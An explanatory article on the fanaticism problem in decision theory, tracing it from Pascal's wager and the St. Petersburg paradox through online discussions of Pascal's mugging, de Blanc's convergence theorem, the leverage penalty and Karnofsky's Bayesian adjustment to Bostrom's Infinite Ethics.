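# How the fanaticism problem moved from online forums into academic decision theory

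## Expected value, tiny probabilities and the meaning of fanaticism

In decision theory, fanaticism is the thesis that even the tiniest chance of a prize is better than any sure good, if the prize is large enough. The thesis matters most in ethics and public policy, where people sometimes have to choose between helping someone for certain and very slightly changing the odds of something enormous, such as human extinction. The underlying puzzle is more than three centuries old. Writers on the blog Overcoming Bias and the forum LessWrong began arguing about the problem in 2007, largely as a question of how an artificial reasoner should choose. By the 2020s, philosophers were studying it formally in their journals, with axioms and proofs.

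### Dyson's Wager

Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, describes a donor with $2,000 to give to one of two charities. One distributes bednets where malaria is endemic, and with the money it will certainly prevent one more death. The price is roughly realistic. Wilkinson cites a 2019 GiveWell estimate of $3,710 per child's death prevented, or about $1,690 for an equivalent benefit once other health gains are counted. The other charity does speculative research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be everywhere in the far future of the universe. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably does not, positronium computers could run human minds living blissful lives, and life could go on indefinitely. There is a minute chance that the research will succeed with this donation and fail without it. Wilkinson calls the choice Dyson's Wager, after the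 physicist Freeman Dyson, who proposed positronium as a medium for computation in a 1981 lecture.

Suppose the chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, where 10¹⁰⁰ is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The standard rule of multiplying value by probability still favors the research, because so many lives are at stake. A donor who follows the rule will almost certainly have let a person die for nothing. The rule would still favor the research even if spending the $2,000 on bednets were certain to save a billion people. In Wilkinson's original case the prize is infinitely many lives, but a large enough finite number gives the same result, and most of the recent debate concerns finite prizes.

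### Expected value and expected utility

A prospect is an option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. The bednets are a prospect with one outcome, a life saved, which has probability 1. The research has two possible outcomes, a vast number of lives with a tiny probability and nothing otherwise.

The expected value of a prospect is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability:

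EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + …

Expected value theory ranks prospects by their expected value. A common argument for it appeals to the long run. Someone who takes the same gamble many times, with independent results, will almost certainly average close to its expected value. If the gamble pays off one time in a hundred, some thousands of repetitions are enough. If it pays off one time in 10¹⁰⁰, no single person will ever come near the number required, so the argument gives that person much less reason to trust the theory's verdicts on such gambles, which are the hardest to accept.

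Kosonen illustrates the rule in *Tiny probabilities of great value* with a series of charities. Charity A saves one person for certain. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people, so it saves 10 lives in expectation and ranks above A. Charity C, with a 0.1% chance of saving 10,000 people, and Charity Z, with a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷, also save 10 lives in expectation, so the rule ranks them equal to B. Many people who would happily give to B balk at giving to Z.

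Expected utility is the same sum computed on a utility function, u, in place of value itself:

EU = p₁u(v₁) + p₂u(v₂) + p₃u(v₃) + …

In moral decisions, a sensible utility function rises as outcomes get better, but not necessarily in proportion to their value. The table compares three utility functions, where the value of an outcome is x, the number of lives saved. One is linear, so expected utility and expected value coincide. Another is the square root of x, and the last, x/(x + 1), approaches 1 but never reaches it.

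| Prospect | Linear: u = x | Square root: u = √x | Bounded: u = x/(x + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 life for certain | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1% chance of 1,000 lives | 10 | 0.32 | just under 0.01 |
| 1% chance of 100,000 lives | 1,000 | 3.16 | just under 0.01 |

The square root reverses the ranking of Charity A and Charity B, since 0.01 × √1,000 is only about 0.32, compared with 1 for the single sure life. The function is risk-averse because each further life adds less utility than the one before. This raises the number of lives a long shot must offer to beat the sure life, but a large enough number always does. At a 1% chance, the threshold is 10,000 lives, and a similar threshold exists for every other positive probability.

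The function in the last column behaves differently because it is bounded, meaning that no outcome's utility can exceed a fixed ceiling. A 1% chance of any outcome has an expected utility below 0.01, while saving one life for certain has a utility of 0.5, so no prize is big enough to make the gamble better. How well this prevents fanaticism depends on how high the ceiling is relative to the utility of saving one life. With x/(x + 1,000,000,000) instead of x/(x + 1), a one-in-a-million chance of saving two million people once again beats saving one person for certain, because the curve is almost a straight line over that range. Kosonen notes that a very high ceiling can still lead to verdicts that seem fanatical.

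A bound on utility also differs from a bound on value. Someone can hold that saving a million lives is exactly a million times as good as saving one, and still use a bounded utility function to choose between risky options. The claim that value itself has an upper bound is an ethical one, and it is harder to believe if each additional happy life adds the same amount of good to the world. Wilkinson assumes totalism, an additive view on which the value of an outcome is the sum of the value in all the lives it contains. Many rival views also allow unlimited value. If the average value per life is what counts, for instance, a world with a single blissful life can have an arbitrarily high average if that life is long enough.

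### The thesis stated exactly

Wilkinson's definition uses two prospects, a safe one and a risky one, and runs essentially as follows.

> **Fanaticism.** For any probability ε > 0 and any finite value v, there is some finite value V such that getting V with probability ε, and 0 otherwise, is better than getting v for certain.

Expected value theory implies this as long as value has no upper limit:

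1. The risky prospect has expected value εV, and the safe one has expected value v.
2. Choose any V greater than v/ε. Then εV is greater than v, so the risky prospect is better.

In Dyson's Wager v is 1 life and ε is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so any finite number of lives above 10¹⁰⁰ will do.

Expected value theory implies fanaticism, but other theories can be fanatical too. Maximizing the expected square root of value, for example, is still fanatical, though the prize has to exceed v/ε² rather than v/ε. Rejecting expected value theory is therefore not enough to avoid fanaticism. Wilkinson observes in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* that various decision theories also imply fanaticism, and the arguments for it that philosophers now take most seriously do not assume expected value theory.

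Fanaticism implies that for each probability there is a prize large enough to be worth pursuing, but it leaves open how large that prize must be. Because the prize can depend on the probability, fanaticism does not imply that some particular prize, say ten billion lives, is worth pursuing however low the odds.

The thesis is also stronger than it looks, because the 0 in the definition is an arbitrary point on the scale of value, like 0 degrees Celsius. An outcome at 0 may contain a great many happy lives, or a great deal of suffering. Only the differences between outcomes matter. In Kosonen's example, a fanatic prefers a minuscule chance of Mega Utopia to the certainty of Utopia, however good Utopia is, provided that Mega Utopia is sufficiently better. A mirror-image thesis covers losses. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) asks how much a person should pay for a tiny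 probability of an astronomically large gain, and how much to avoid a tiny probability of an astronomically large loss. Some people find the fanatical answer easier to accept for losses, perhaps because insurance has made it familiar.

Anti-fanaticism is the opposing thesis that sufficiently small probabilities must carry only limited weight, whatever the stakes. On this view, rationality requires there to be some sure value v and some probability ε such that no V, however large, makes an ε chance of V better than v. An agent with the utility function x/(x + 1) meets this requirement, because it prefers one sure life to a 1% chance of any number of lives. Rationality might also require neither attitude, and Tarsney defends an intermediate view of that sort.

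Terms vary slightly between authors. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it recommends giving up a sure thing, no matter how good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of enormous gain. Recklessness in this sense is almost the same as fanaticism.

### Stochastic dominance

Much of the formal debate depends on the principle that a prospect is better than any other prospect it stochastically dominates. One prospect stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it gives at least as high a chance of an outcome at least that good, and for some level it gives a higher chance. People on every side can accept this principle, at least at the outset.

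Prospect A has a 50% chance each of yielding 1 and 3, and prospect B has a 50% chance each of yielding 0 and 2. A is certain to yield at least 1, while B has only a 50% chance of doing so. Both have a 50% chance of yielding at least 2. A has a 50% chance of yielding at least 3, and B has no chance of that. So A dominates B. This is true even if the two prospects depend on different coin flips, in which case B might yield 2 while A yields 1, because dominance depends only on the probabilities of each prospect's outcomes.

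Neither a 10% chance of 100 nor a sure 1 dominates the other, because the sure option is more likely to yield at least 1 (100% against 10%) and the gamble is more likely to yield at least 100 (10% against 0%). The same is true of the safe and risky prospects in the definition of fanaticism whenever V is larger than v and ε is less than 1. Dominance alone therefore cannot settle that choice, and a fanatic and an anti-fanatic can both obey the principle. Wilkinson points out that it is far weaker than expected value theory and leaves room for risk aversion.

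Fanaticism connects the finite and infinite versions of Dyson's Wager. If fanaticism is true, some finite number of blissful lives at probability ε is better than one life saved for certain. Infinitely many such lives at the same probability are better still, by stochastic dominance. By transitivity (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), the positronium research is therefore better than the bednets. Anyone who rejects this verdict in the original wager but accepts stochastic dominance and transitivity must also reject fanaticism.

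### The older history

Blaise Pascal's wager, from his seventeenth-century *Pensées*, is the best-known precursor of the fanaticism problem. Pascal argued that a person unsure whether God exists should live as a believer, because any positive chance of eternal happiness outweighs the finite sacrifices of a pious life. This depends on the reward being infinite, since infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity. A critic can therefore try to stop the argument by denying that anything has infinite value.

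Denying infinite prizes does not dispose of the puzzle that Nicolaus Bernoulli sent to the mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort in September 1713. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* traces its development. Bernoulli's version used a die, and Gabriel Cramér replaced it with a coin in 1728. In the form now usual, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins $2ⁿ, where n is the number of flips. The expected value is

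½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

a sum that grows without limit, although every possible prize is finite. By this reckoning a player should pay any finite price for a game that three times in four returns no more than $4. The philosopher Ian Hacking guessed, in a remark that an older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that few people would pay even $25.

Cramér offered two remedies, both still in use in some form. The first was to cap the utility of money, on the grounds that a sensible person gets no more from an immense sum than from 10 or 20 million coins. The second was to value money by its square root. In Cramér's version of the game, where the prizes start at one coin and double, this gives an expected utility of about 1.71. That is the utility of roughly 2.9 coins, a believable price for the game. Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, proposed a logarithmic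 function in 1738, in the journal of the St. Petersburg academy from which the paradox takes its name.

The square root and the logarithm resolve the paradox only for the prizes in the original game. Karl Menger showed in 1934 that larger prizes bring it back. With a square-root utility function, paying 4ⁿ coins instead of 2ⁿ makes the expected utility infinite again, because the square root of 4ⁿ is 2ⁿ. Large enough prizes do the same for any utility function without an upper bound. The square-root function in the table above failed to prevent fanaticism for the same reason.

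The French naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon argued that some outcomes are so improbable as to be "morally impossible", and that a rational person should disregard them. He made the argument in a 1777 essay on degrees of certainty and the moral value of money, which Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca translate into English in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*. Buffon based his threshold on mortality tables, which put the odds against a healthy man of fifty-six dying within the next day at 10,189 to 1. Such a man pays no attention to that risk, so Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000. Under this rule, only the first thirteen flips of the coin game count, which reduces the game's value to about $13, and Dyson's Wager is disregarded entirely.

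The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two difficulties for Buffon. First, the fact that people ignore such chances does not show that they should. Second, every ordering of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷, so a person who ignored every outcome below the threshold would ignore all the orderings, even though one of them must occur. The card example counts against a crude version of the rule, and later defenders have tried to state the rule more carefully.

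In the twentieth century, economists mostly returned to capping utility. Kenneth Arrow argued that a rational agent's utility function should be bounded because the St. Petersburg paradox is otherwise unavoidable, and *Mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox* lists Menger, William Vickrey, Paul Samuelson and Robert Aumann among those who added a finite bound. The dispute was over what could justify one. In *The St. Petersburg paradox*, a 1977 comment in the *Journal of Economic Theory*, Aumann pointed out that the prizes could be religious or aesthetic experiences, or research with spectacular results, rather than money or goods. That weakens any defense of the cap that relies on how little a rich person gains from another million. Aumann, and later Mark Machina in 1982, also remarked that it is odd to let outcomes of arbitrarily low probability carry unlimited weight. Their remark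 is very close to the modern objection to fanaticism, though it arose as a side issue in a debate about the axioms of expected utility.

The forums revived this material and altered it. In Pascal's mugging, the case they made famous, a stranger demands money and claims, without evidence, that something vast is at stake. As in Pascal's wager, there is a single improbable prize, but here it is finite, so objections to infinite value do not apply. The case also does not need the endless list of outcomes in the coin game. Cramér and the economists had mostly looked for the fault in how people value prizes. The forum writers were thinking of an ideal reasoner that assigns probabilities by a formal rule, and many of them suspected that the fault was in the probabilities.

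## The forum view that the fault lies in an ideal reasoner's probabilities

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on artificial intelligence, posted *Pascal's Mugging* on Overcoming Bias on October 19, 2007. In the post, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill an unimaginably large number of people. Almost anyone would refuse, and Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay. But the most precise account he knew of how an ideal reasoner forms its beliefs seemed to imply that he should pay, and he could not say exactly where it went wrong.

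### The Solomonoff prior

An ideal reasoner needs a starting probability, called a prior, for every hypothesis before it has any evidence. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a general way to choose priors. He represented each hypothesis as a computer program that generates predictions, and gave a program n bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Each extra bit halves the weight, which formalizes Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations.

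The penalty for complexity is steep, but ordinary evidence can overcome it. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits to write down starts at odds of about a million to one against. To reach roughly even odds, the reasoner needs evidence that is about a million times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. In a follow-up, *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky points out that evidence this strong is easier to get than it sounds. Anyone who watches 20 coin flips ends up believing in a particular sequence that had about a one-in-a-million chance beforehand.

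The Solomonoff prior depends only on a program's length. How long the program would run and how much memory it would fill make no difference, and a very short program can produce a very large number. Yudkowsky used a notation devised by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, in which each added arrow means repeating the previous operation:

- 3↑3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27
- 3↑↑3 = 3↑(3↑3) = 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987
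- 3↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑(3↑↑3), a tower of exponents containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes

Nobody could write out 3↑↑↑3 in ordinary digits, since the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms to write with, but a few lines of code define it. The mugger threatens 3↑↑↑↑3 people, which is 3↑↑↑(3↑↑↑3). Yudkowsky's argument then goes like this (the million bits are only an illustration):

1. The mugger's story is more complicated than it sounds. Our world would have to be a simulation, running inside an environment with immense computing power, and the mugger would have to be in contact with that environment. So the story has a very low prior probability.
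2. Suppose a full description takes a million bits. The probability is then 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰³⁰.
3. Changing the number of victims from one to 3↑↑↑↑3 adds only a few bits to the description. The probability barely falls, while the stakes become 3↑↑↑↑3 times as large.
4. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by 10⁻³⁰¹⁰³⁰ leaves a number that is, for practical purposes, still 3↑↑↑↑3. The expected loss from refusing is far greater than five dollars.

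A familiar answer to Pascal's original wager is that for every god who rewards believers there might be another who rewards only atheists. Since both rewards are infinite, it is easy to argue that they cancel. Yudkowsky noted that finite stakes are harder to dismiss this way, because they cancel only if the opposing probabilities are exactly equal. Any difference between the probabilities, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, gives a figure that outweighs everything on Earth.

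A person can laugh off the mugger, but Yudkowsky was concerned about an artificial reasoner that really did choose by calculating complexities and probabilities. He rejected the idea, which programmers sometimes hold, that a machine is like a servant who will ignore an absurd instruction: "An AI is its code." A machine built on the Solomonoff prior would have no separate common sense to notice that its answer was ridiculous, so a philosopher who tried the mugging on it as a joke might take control of everything it did.

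So Yudkowsky looked for the rule behind his own refusal. He wondered whether he was ignoring sufficiently small probabilities, or resisting any argument that "anyone could make". He also considered lowering the prior of hypotheses that need a lot of computing time or memory. This would stop the mugger, but Yudkowsky doubted that such hypotheses really are less likely. By the same logic, the galaxies are probably tiny lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop takes less computation than real galaxies. He had discussed a variant of the problem with Nick Hay, Peter de Blanc and Marcello Herreshoff in the summer of 2006, and still had no satisfactory answer. He ended the post by offering the problem to any analytic philosophers reading the blog.

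There are good reasons to look for the mistake in the probabilities. A claim about N lives adds N times its probability to the expected number of lives at stake. If the probability falls at least as fast as 1/N, a mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number. Under the Solomonoff prior, the probability falls far more slowly whenever the number has a short description. Ordinary judgment seems to work differently, since a stranger who claims power over trillions of people is much less believable than one who claims to have a knife. Changing the prior would also let the reasoner go on counting every life equally and maximizing expected utility, and nothing in the mugger's story is a reason to doubt either.

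The complexity penalty can handle moderately large numbers. Yudkowsky calculates that if the mugger offers to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives, a story that takes more than 332 bits to describe is improbable enough to offset the prize. For a googolplex of lives, which is 10 raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰, the story would have to be more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits long, and the mugger's is far shorter. Yudkowsky therefore thought that Nick Bostrom's later version for a philosophy journal, with a prize of 10¹⁸ days of happiness, used too small a number to show the problem.

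### Replies in the comment thread

Tom McCabe, one of the first people to comment on *Pascal's Mugging*, argued that refusing to pay is as likely to save the victims as to kill them. Typing QWERTYUIOP might also cause a catastrophe in some outside world, but it might equally prevent one, and nobody hesitates to type it. A commenter named Andrew agreed that paying could kill the victims instead of saving them. He added that a person who can imagine a number as large as 3↑↑↑↑3 can also imagine a probability as small as 1/(3↑↑↑↑3).

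Yudkowsky answered that a reasoner has to calculate its probabilities rather than choose convenient ones, and nothing guarantees that the results for the two opposite hypotheses will be exactly equal. If they differ by as little as 2 to the power of minus a googolplex, the difference times 3↑↑↑↑3 is still about 3↑↑↑↑3. If the opposite hypothesis turns out to be more probable, the machine will give *not* paying the same overwhelming priority. Another commenter, Nick Tarleton, thought it very implausible that the mugger's words were no evidence at all. McCabe's point is sound for the keyboard, where nothing favors either hypothesis, but it fails for the mugger unless people who make such threats are exactly as likely to do the opposite as to carry them out.

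Other commenters looked for the mistake in the utilities. Steve suggested that the badness of deaths levels off as the number grows, much as the usefulness of money does. Tarleton proposed restating the threat as 3↑↑↑↑3 units of disutility, measured on the victim's own utility function, so that any leveling off is already included. Only a ceiling on utility defeats that version. Tarleton recalled de Blanc telling him that a consistent utility function must have one, and hoped that a realistic ceiling would be low enough to remove the problem, though he still wanted a general solution. He also relayed Michael Vassar's idea that any number of identical lives should count as one, since there cannot be 3↑↑↑↑3 distinct human beings. Someone else generalized this, suggesting that a scenario's utility should grow no faster than its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that describes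 it.

The thread stayed open for years, and one commenter made early use of the word that philosophers later adopted. The commenter wrote that someone whose utilities differ by a factor of X is at risk of becoming "a fanatic who banks on scenarios that only occur with probability 1/X", and concluded that anyone who finds such behavior silly must have a utility function with a narrower range. This is close to the modern connection between fanaticism and unbounded utility, though it lacks a formal definition. The commenter attributed the problem to utilities, whereas Yudkowsky had attributed it to the prior.

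One comment recommended refusing as a matter of policy, because a person known to take such threats seriously will attract people who make them and will then be less able to respond to a real one. This is a good reason not to pay actual muggers, who respond to incentives, but the problem can arise without one. As a commenter named Mitchell observed, people can mug themselves by wondering whether 3↑↑↑↑3 lives depend on what they do next, and a reputation for refusing does not help with that.

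### De Blanc's theorem

Two months after the post, Peter de Blanc, one of the people Yudkowsky had talked to in 2006, proved that the difficulty is much more general than the mugging. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that gives an unknown environment a number as input and gets a number back. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and wants the expected utility of a new one. The theorem has these assumptions:

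- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that fits the results so far.
- Each of those hypotheses has a positive probability. The probabilities need not be computable, but there must be a computable positive floor beneath them, which depends on a program's position in a list of all programs. The Solomonoff prior meets this condition.
- Utility depends on the number that the environment returns, and its absolute value is at least as large as some computable function without an upper limit.

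Under these assumptions, the new input has no expected utility. The sum that should define it does not converge. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs returns for the new input, leaving out programs that never finish. No computable function keeps up with B. Whatever computable function f one chooses, B(n) is larger than f(n) for infinitely many n.
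2. For each n, take the program that returns B(n) and convert it into a hypothesis about the environment. The new hypothesis matches all the agent's data, but predicts that the untried input will bring an outcome with a utility of at least B(n), positive or negative.
3. The conversion is mechanical, so the floor on the probabilities still applies. There is a computable function q such that the hypothesis has a probability of at least 1/q(n).
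4. B(n) is at least q(n) for infinitely many n. Each time, the hypothesis adds a term of size 1 or more to the expected utility.
5. A sum can converge only if its terms shrink toward zero, and infinitely many of these do not.

De Blanc concludes that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. An ideal reasoner with an unbounded computable utility function therefore cannot rank its options by expected utility, even if nobody ever threatens it, because the hypotheses that cause the divergence are among its beliefs from the start. This is worse than losing five dollars to the mugger, since an agent that pays can still rank its options.

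The theorem leaves open whether the probabilities or the utilities should change. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) extended the result to agents that interact with their environment repeatedly, such as AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal AI. He admits that it is questionable to assume that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. This is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of family and friends rather than about the family and friends themselves. He notes that the agent could avoid the result by caring about something other than its perceptions, using an uncomputable utility function, or considering fewer hypotheses. He suggests that the simplest solution may be to bound the utility function, which agrees with some of the replies to Yudkowsky and with the economists who had capped utility to deal with the St.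 Petersburg paradox.

### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson, who also wrote for Overcoming Bias, proposed a change to the probabilities that became the forum's most influential answer. If one person in a population controls the fate of N others, someone who knows only that they belong to that population has about a 1 in N chance of being the person in control. Multiplying this chance by the N lives at stake gives about 1 however large N is, so a larger N does not raise the expected number of lives affected. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty in *Pascal's Muggle*, because it lowers the probability of having great influence over others.

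The table compares it with the complexity penalty built into the Solomonoff prior. The mugger now offers to save N lives for five dollars, and the table gives the expected number of lives saved by paying. The assumptions are that the story takes 1,000 bits to describe, which corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and that specifying N adds almost no bits.

| Lives on offer | Complexity penalty alone | Leverage penalty alone | Both penalties |
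|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻²⁹⁸ | 1 | 10⁻³⁰¹ |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 10⁻²⁰¹ | 1 | 10⁻³⁰¹ |
| A googolplex | about a googolplex | 1 | 10⁻³⁰¹ |

With a leverage penalty, naming a larger number no longer helps the mugger, but evidence does. If the mugger does something that is 1,000 times as likely if the offer is honest as if it is not, the expected number of lives rises by a factor of 1,000, whatever N is. Hanson's proposal also has a better justification than a penalty on large computations. Even if a vast universe is likely, a given inhabitant is unlikely to be in a position to decide the fate of the rest, as counting the inhabitants shows.

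Yudkowsky objects that such a low prior may be impossible to overcome. He imagines a mugger who responds to a refusal by tearing open the sky in blue fire. The person being mugged accepts that the mugger has extraordinary powers but still denies that a googolplex lives depend on five dollars. Raising a prior of one in a googolplex to even odds takes roughly 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence, far more than human senses can supply. It will always be more likely that the person's neurons have rearranged themselves by chance and produced a hallucination than that the mugger's claim is true.

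The same reasoning interferes with science. In a second scene, a physicist shows the Muggle simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. The equations also imply that humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people, which would give the people now on Earth immense leverage over the future. The Muggle therefore rejects the equations, even though they fit the data.

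Yudkowsky does not think the penalty causes this trouble for claims about the universe as physicists currently understand it. He supposes, very roughly, that the reachable galaxies could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that about 10¹¹ humans have lived so far. That puts the prior probability of being among the few who decide what happens to all those later lives at around 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that takes only 226 bits of evidence, and a person's eyes deliver about a million bits a second, so looking around the room can be enough. The trouble begins with numbers so large that no human experience could be rare enough to overcome the penalty.

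Even with those numbers, a Muggle who multiplies correctly will behave fairly sensibly. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times as likely if the mugger is honest. The probability that the offer is genuine then rises from 1/N to a billion over N, which makes the expected benefit a billion lives. The Muggle therefore pays the five dollars, though still almost certain that the mugger is lying. Yudkowsky thought this was better than ignoring the evidence, but "a bit suspicious", and he was reluctant to program it into an AI.

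The mugger has another argument for people who refuse to pay now but admit that a miracle would convince them. By Bayes's theorem, the odds on a hypothesis after seeing some evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by the strength of the evidence. On Yudkowsky's generous estimate, a century of sensory experience can favor a hypothesis by at most 10 to the power 10²⁶ to one. If some possible experience would bring the mugger's story to even odds, then its probability must already be at least about one in 10 to the power 10²⁶. 3↑↑↑3 is so large that the expected benefit of paying is astronomical even at this probability, so the mugger concludes that they should pay now.

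This is a serious problem for any solution that relies on extremely low priors, because the reasoner must either be impossible to convince or agree to pay before the mugger has shown any evidence. Yudkowsky avoids this by giving up strict consistency. He argues that nobody has the computing power to work out everything their beliefs imply, so a person who really saw the sky open should conclude that the original prior was a mistake, not merely update it. Imagining the event does not oblige anyone to make that correction. This plausibly describes how sensible people behave, but Yudkowsky had originally wanted a rule for a machine that might have only its formal prior, and he admitted that this part of his answer was "a tad underspecified".

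The leverage penalty alone also cannot make the sum of expected utilities finite. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 1/N to saving N lives, 1/(N + 1) to saving N + 1 lives, and so on. Each term contributes one expected life, so the total is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, as in the St. Petersburg game. Yudkowsky therefore combined the leverage penalty with the complexity penalty. The leverage penalty cancels the number of lives, leaving only the complexity weights, which have a finite sum. This is consistent with de Blanc's theorem, which assumes that the prior has a positive computable lower bound. A prior that shrinks in proportion to the size of the outcome has no such bound.

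Counting people is less helpful if the mugger threatens a single victim with 3↑↑↑↑3 units of suffering. Yudkowsky suggested that the reasoning could apply to points in a network of causes rather than to people, but he did not develop this far. He called the combined prior his best current proposal. He first labeled the problem "semi-open", then "wide-open".

### Karnofsky's Bayesian adjustment

In *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), published by the charity evaluator GiveWell, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued against donors who act on rough estimates of a charity's impact as if they were exact. He had often heard, for example, that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best, because the stakes are so high that "any imaginable probability of success" is enough. He believed that such estimates need a much larger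 correction than people usually make, and that the same correction justifies refusing the mugger.

The website BeerAdvocate used a simple version of the correction. Its formula added ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average score, which was then 3.66 out of 5. One five-star review raised a new beer to only about 3.8, while a hundred raised it to about 4.9. The imaginary reviews kept a single rave review, which is probably a fluke, from raising the score much.

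For charities, Karnofsky used a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with calculations by Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic. Suppose that the values of a person's possible actions are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone estimates that an action has a value of X, and the estimate has a normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The best guess is an average of 0 and X, with each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

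adjusted value = (0 × 1 + X × 1/s²) / (1 + 1/s²) = X/(1 + s²)

An estimate of 1,000 shrinks to 500 if its error is 1, and to about 9.9 if its error is 10. Karnofsky's key assumption was that wilder claims are also less reliable, so the error grows with the estimate. If the error s equals the estimate X, the adjusted value is X/(1 + X²), which is just under 1/X. The table compares this with a cruder correction, in which the donor assumes a 99.99% chance that the claim is worthless.

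| Claimed value | Assuming a 99.99% chance of error | Karnofsky's adjustment, with s = X |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.099 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.000001 |

A large enough claim always defeats the crude correction, even though the correction looks cautious. Under Karnofsky's adjustment, exaggerating a threat reduces its weight. A threat against 100 people carries less weight than a threat against one, and a threat against 3↑↑↑3 people carries almost none. Good evidence still counts because it reduces s. Karnofsky did not expect donors to do the calculation explicitly, and he trusted his intuitions about unreliable estimates more than he trusted the model.

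The result depends heavily on the normal distribution's thin tails. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013), a reply on LessWrong, calculates that a value ten standard deviations from the mean has a prior density about 10⁻²² times the density at the center. At 1,000 standard deviations, the ratio is a decimal point followed by more than 217,000 zeros. The model therefore assigns almost no probability to enormous effects before anyone has examined the evidence for them. The reply also repeats Yudkowsky's warning that a reliable estimate should almost never land so far outside the prior, and that when one does, the prior is probably wrong.

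Karnofsky thought his main point would survive a log-normal prior, in which the logarithm of a charity's value follows a bell curve. According to the LessWrong reply, such priors can still justify large corrections, but the corrections are probably not always large enough to reverse a decision, because very high values contribute more to the average. The philosopher Toby Ord, who commented on Karnofsky's post within days, agreed that estimates need adjusting. He thought normal and log-normal distributions were often good approximations for health charities, but that neither was right for the mugger.

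Suppose, for simplicity, that a claim of value X is either entirely true or worthless. Its adjusted value is then X multiplied by the chance that it is true, so the result depends heavily on how quickly that chance falls as X grows. If the chance falls as 1/X², a claim of 1,000 is worth 0.001. If it falls as 1/X, as with the leverage penalty, every claim is worth 1. If it falls as 1/√X, a claim of 1,000 is worth about 32, and larger claims are worth more without limit. Karnofsky wanted to base the prior on life experience, but all three curves could fit everything a donor has observed, because nobody has a record of how often claims about 3↑↑↑3 lives turn out to be true.

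## How the problem reached journals and universities

Yudkowsky had offered the mugging to any analytic philosophers who read Overcoming Bias, and at least one of them, Nick Bostrom, was already working on a closely related problem. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that studied threats to humanity's long-term survival until the university closed it in April 2024. Bostrom (2011) named the fanaticism problem in *Infinite Ethics*. He had circulated preprints in 2003, 2005, 2008 and 2009 before the paper appeared in a journal, the first of them four years before Yudkowsky's post.

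### The fanaticism problem in *Infinite Ethics*

Bostrom began from cosmology. The universe may well be infinite, and if it is, it probably contains infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones. A person can add or remove only a finite amount of good or bad, which leaves an infinite total the same size. Any moral theory that adds up all the good and bad in the world then implies that it makes no moral difference whether someone causes a holocaust or prevents one. Bostrom called this "infinitarian paralysis".

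People faced with Pascal's wager can say that they do not want Heaven infinitely much. Bostrom pointed out that a theory of this kind has no such escape, because it is committed to counting every life, however many there are. He therefore looked at ways to repair the theory, including one he called the extended decision rule:

1. For each available act, take the probability that the world contains infinite good and only finite bad, given that act. Subtract the probability that it contains infinite bad and only finite good. Keep the acts with the largest difference.
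2. If several acts remain, choose the one with the highest expected value on the assumption that the world is finite.

If nothing people do changes the probability of infinite good or infinite bad, step 1 ends in a tie and step 2 gives familiar advice, such as feeding the starving. But step 1 has absolute priority. If an act raises the probability of infinite good by 0.00000000000001% and does not change the probability of infinite bad, the rule requires it even if it is certain to destroy a million human species. Bostrom introduced this as "what we may term the fanaticism problem".

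Bostrom thought the rule would distort decisions now, as well as giving strange but perhaps tolerable verdicts in far-fetched cases. Any coherent story about a deity with infinite powers presumably has some positive probability, and under the rule such stories would outweigh every ordinary consideration.

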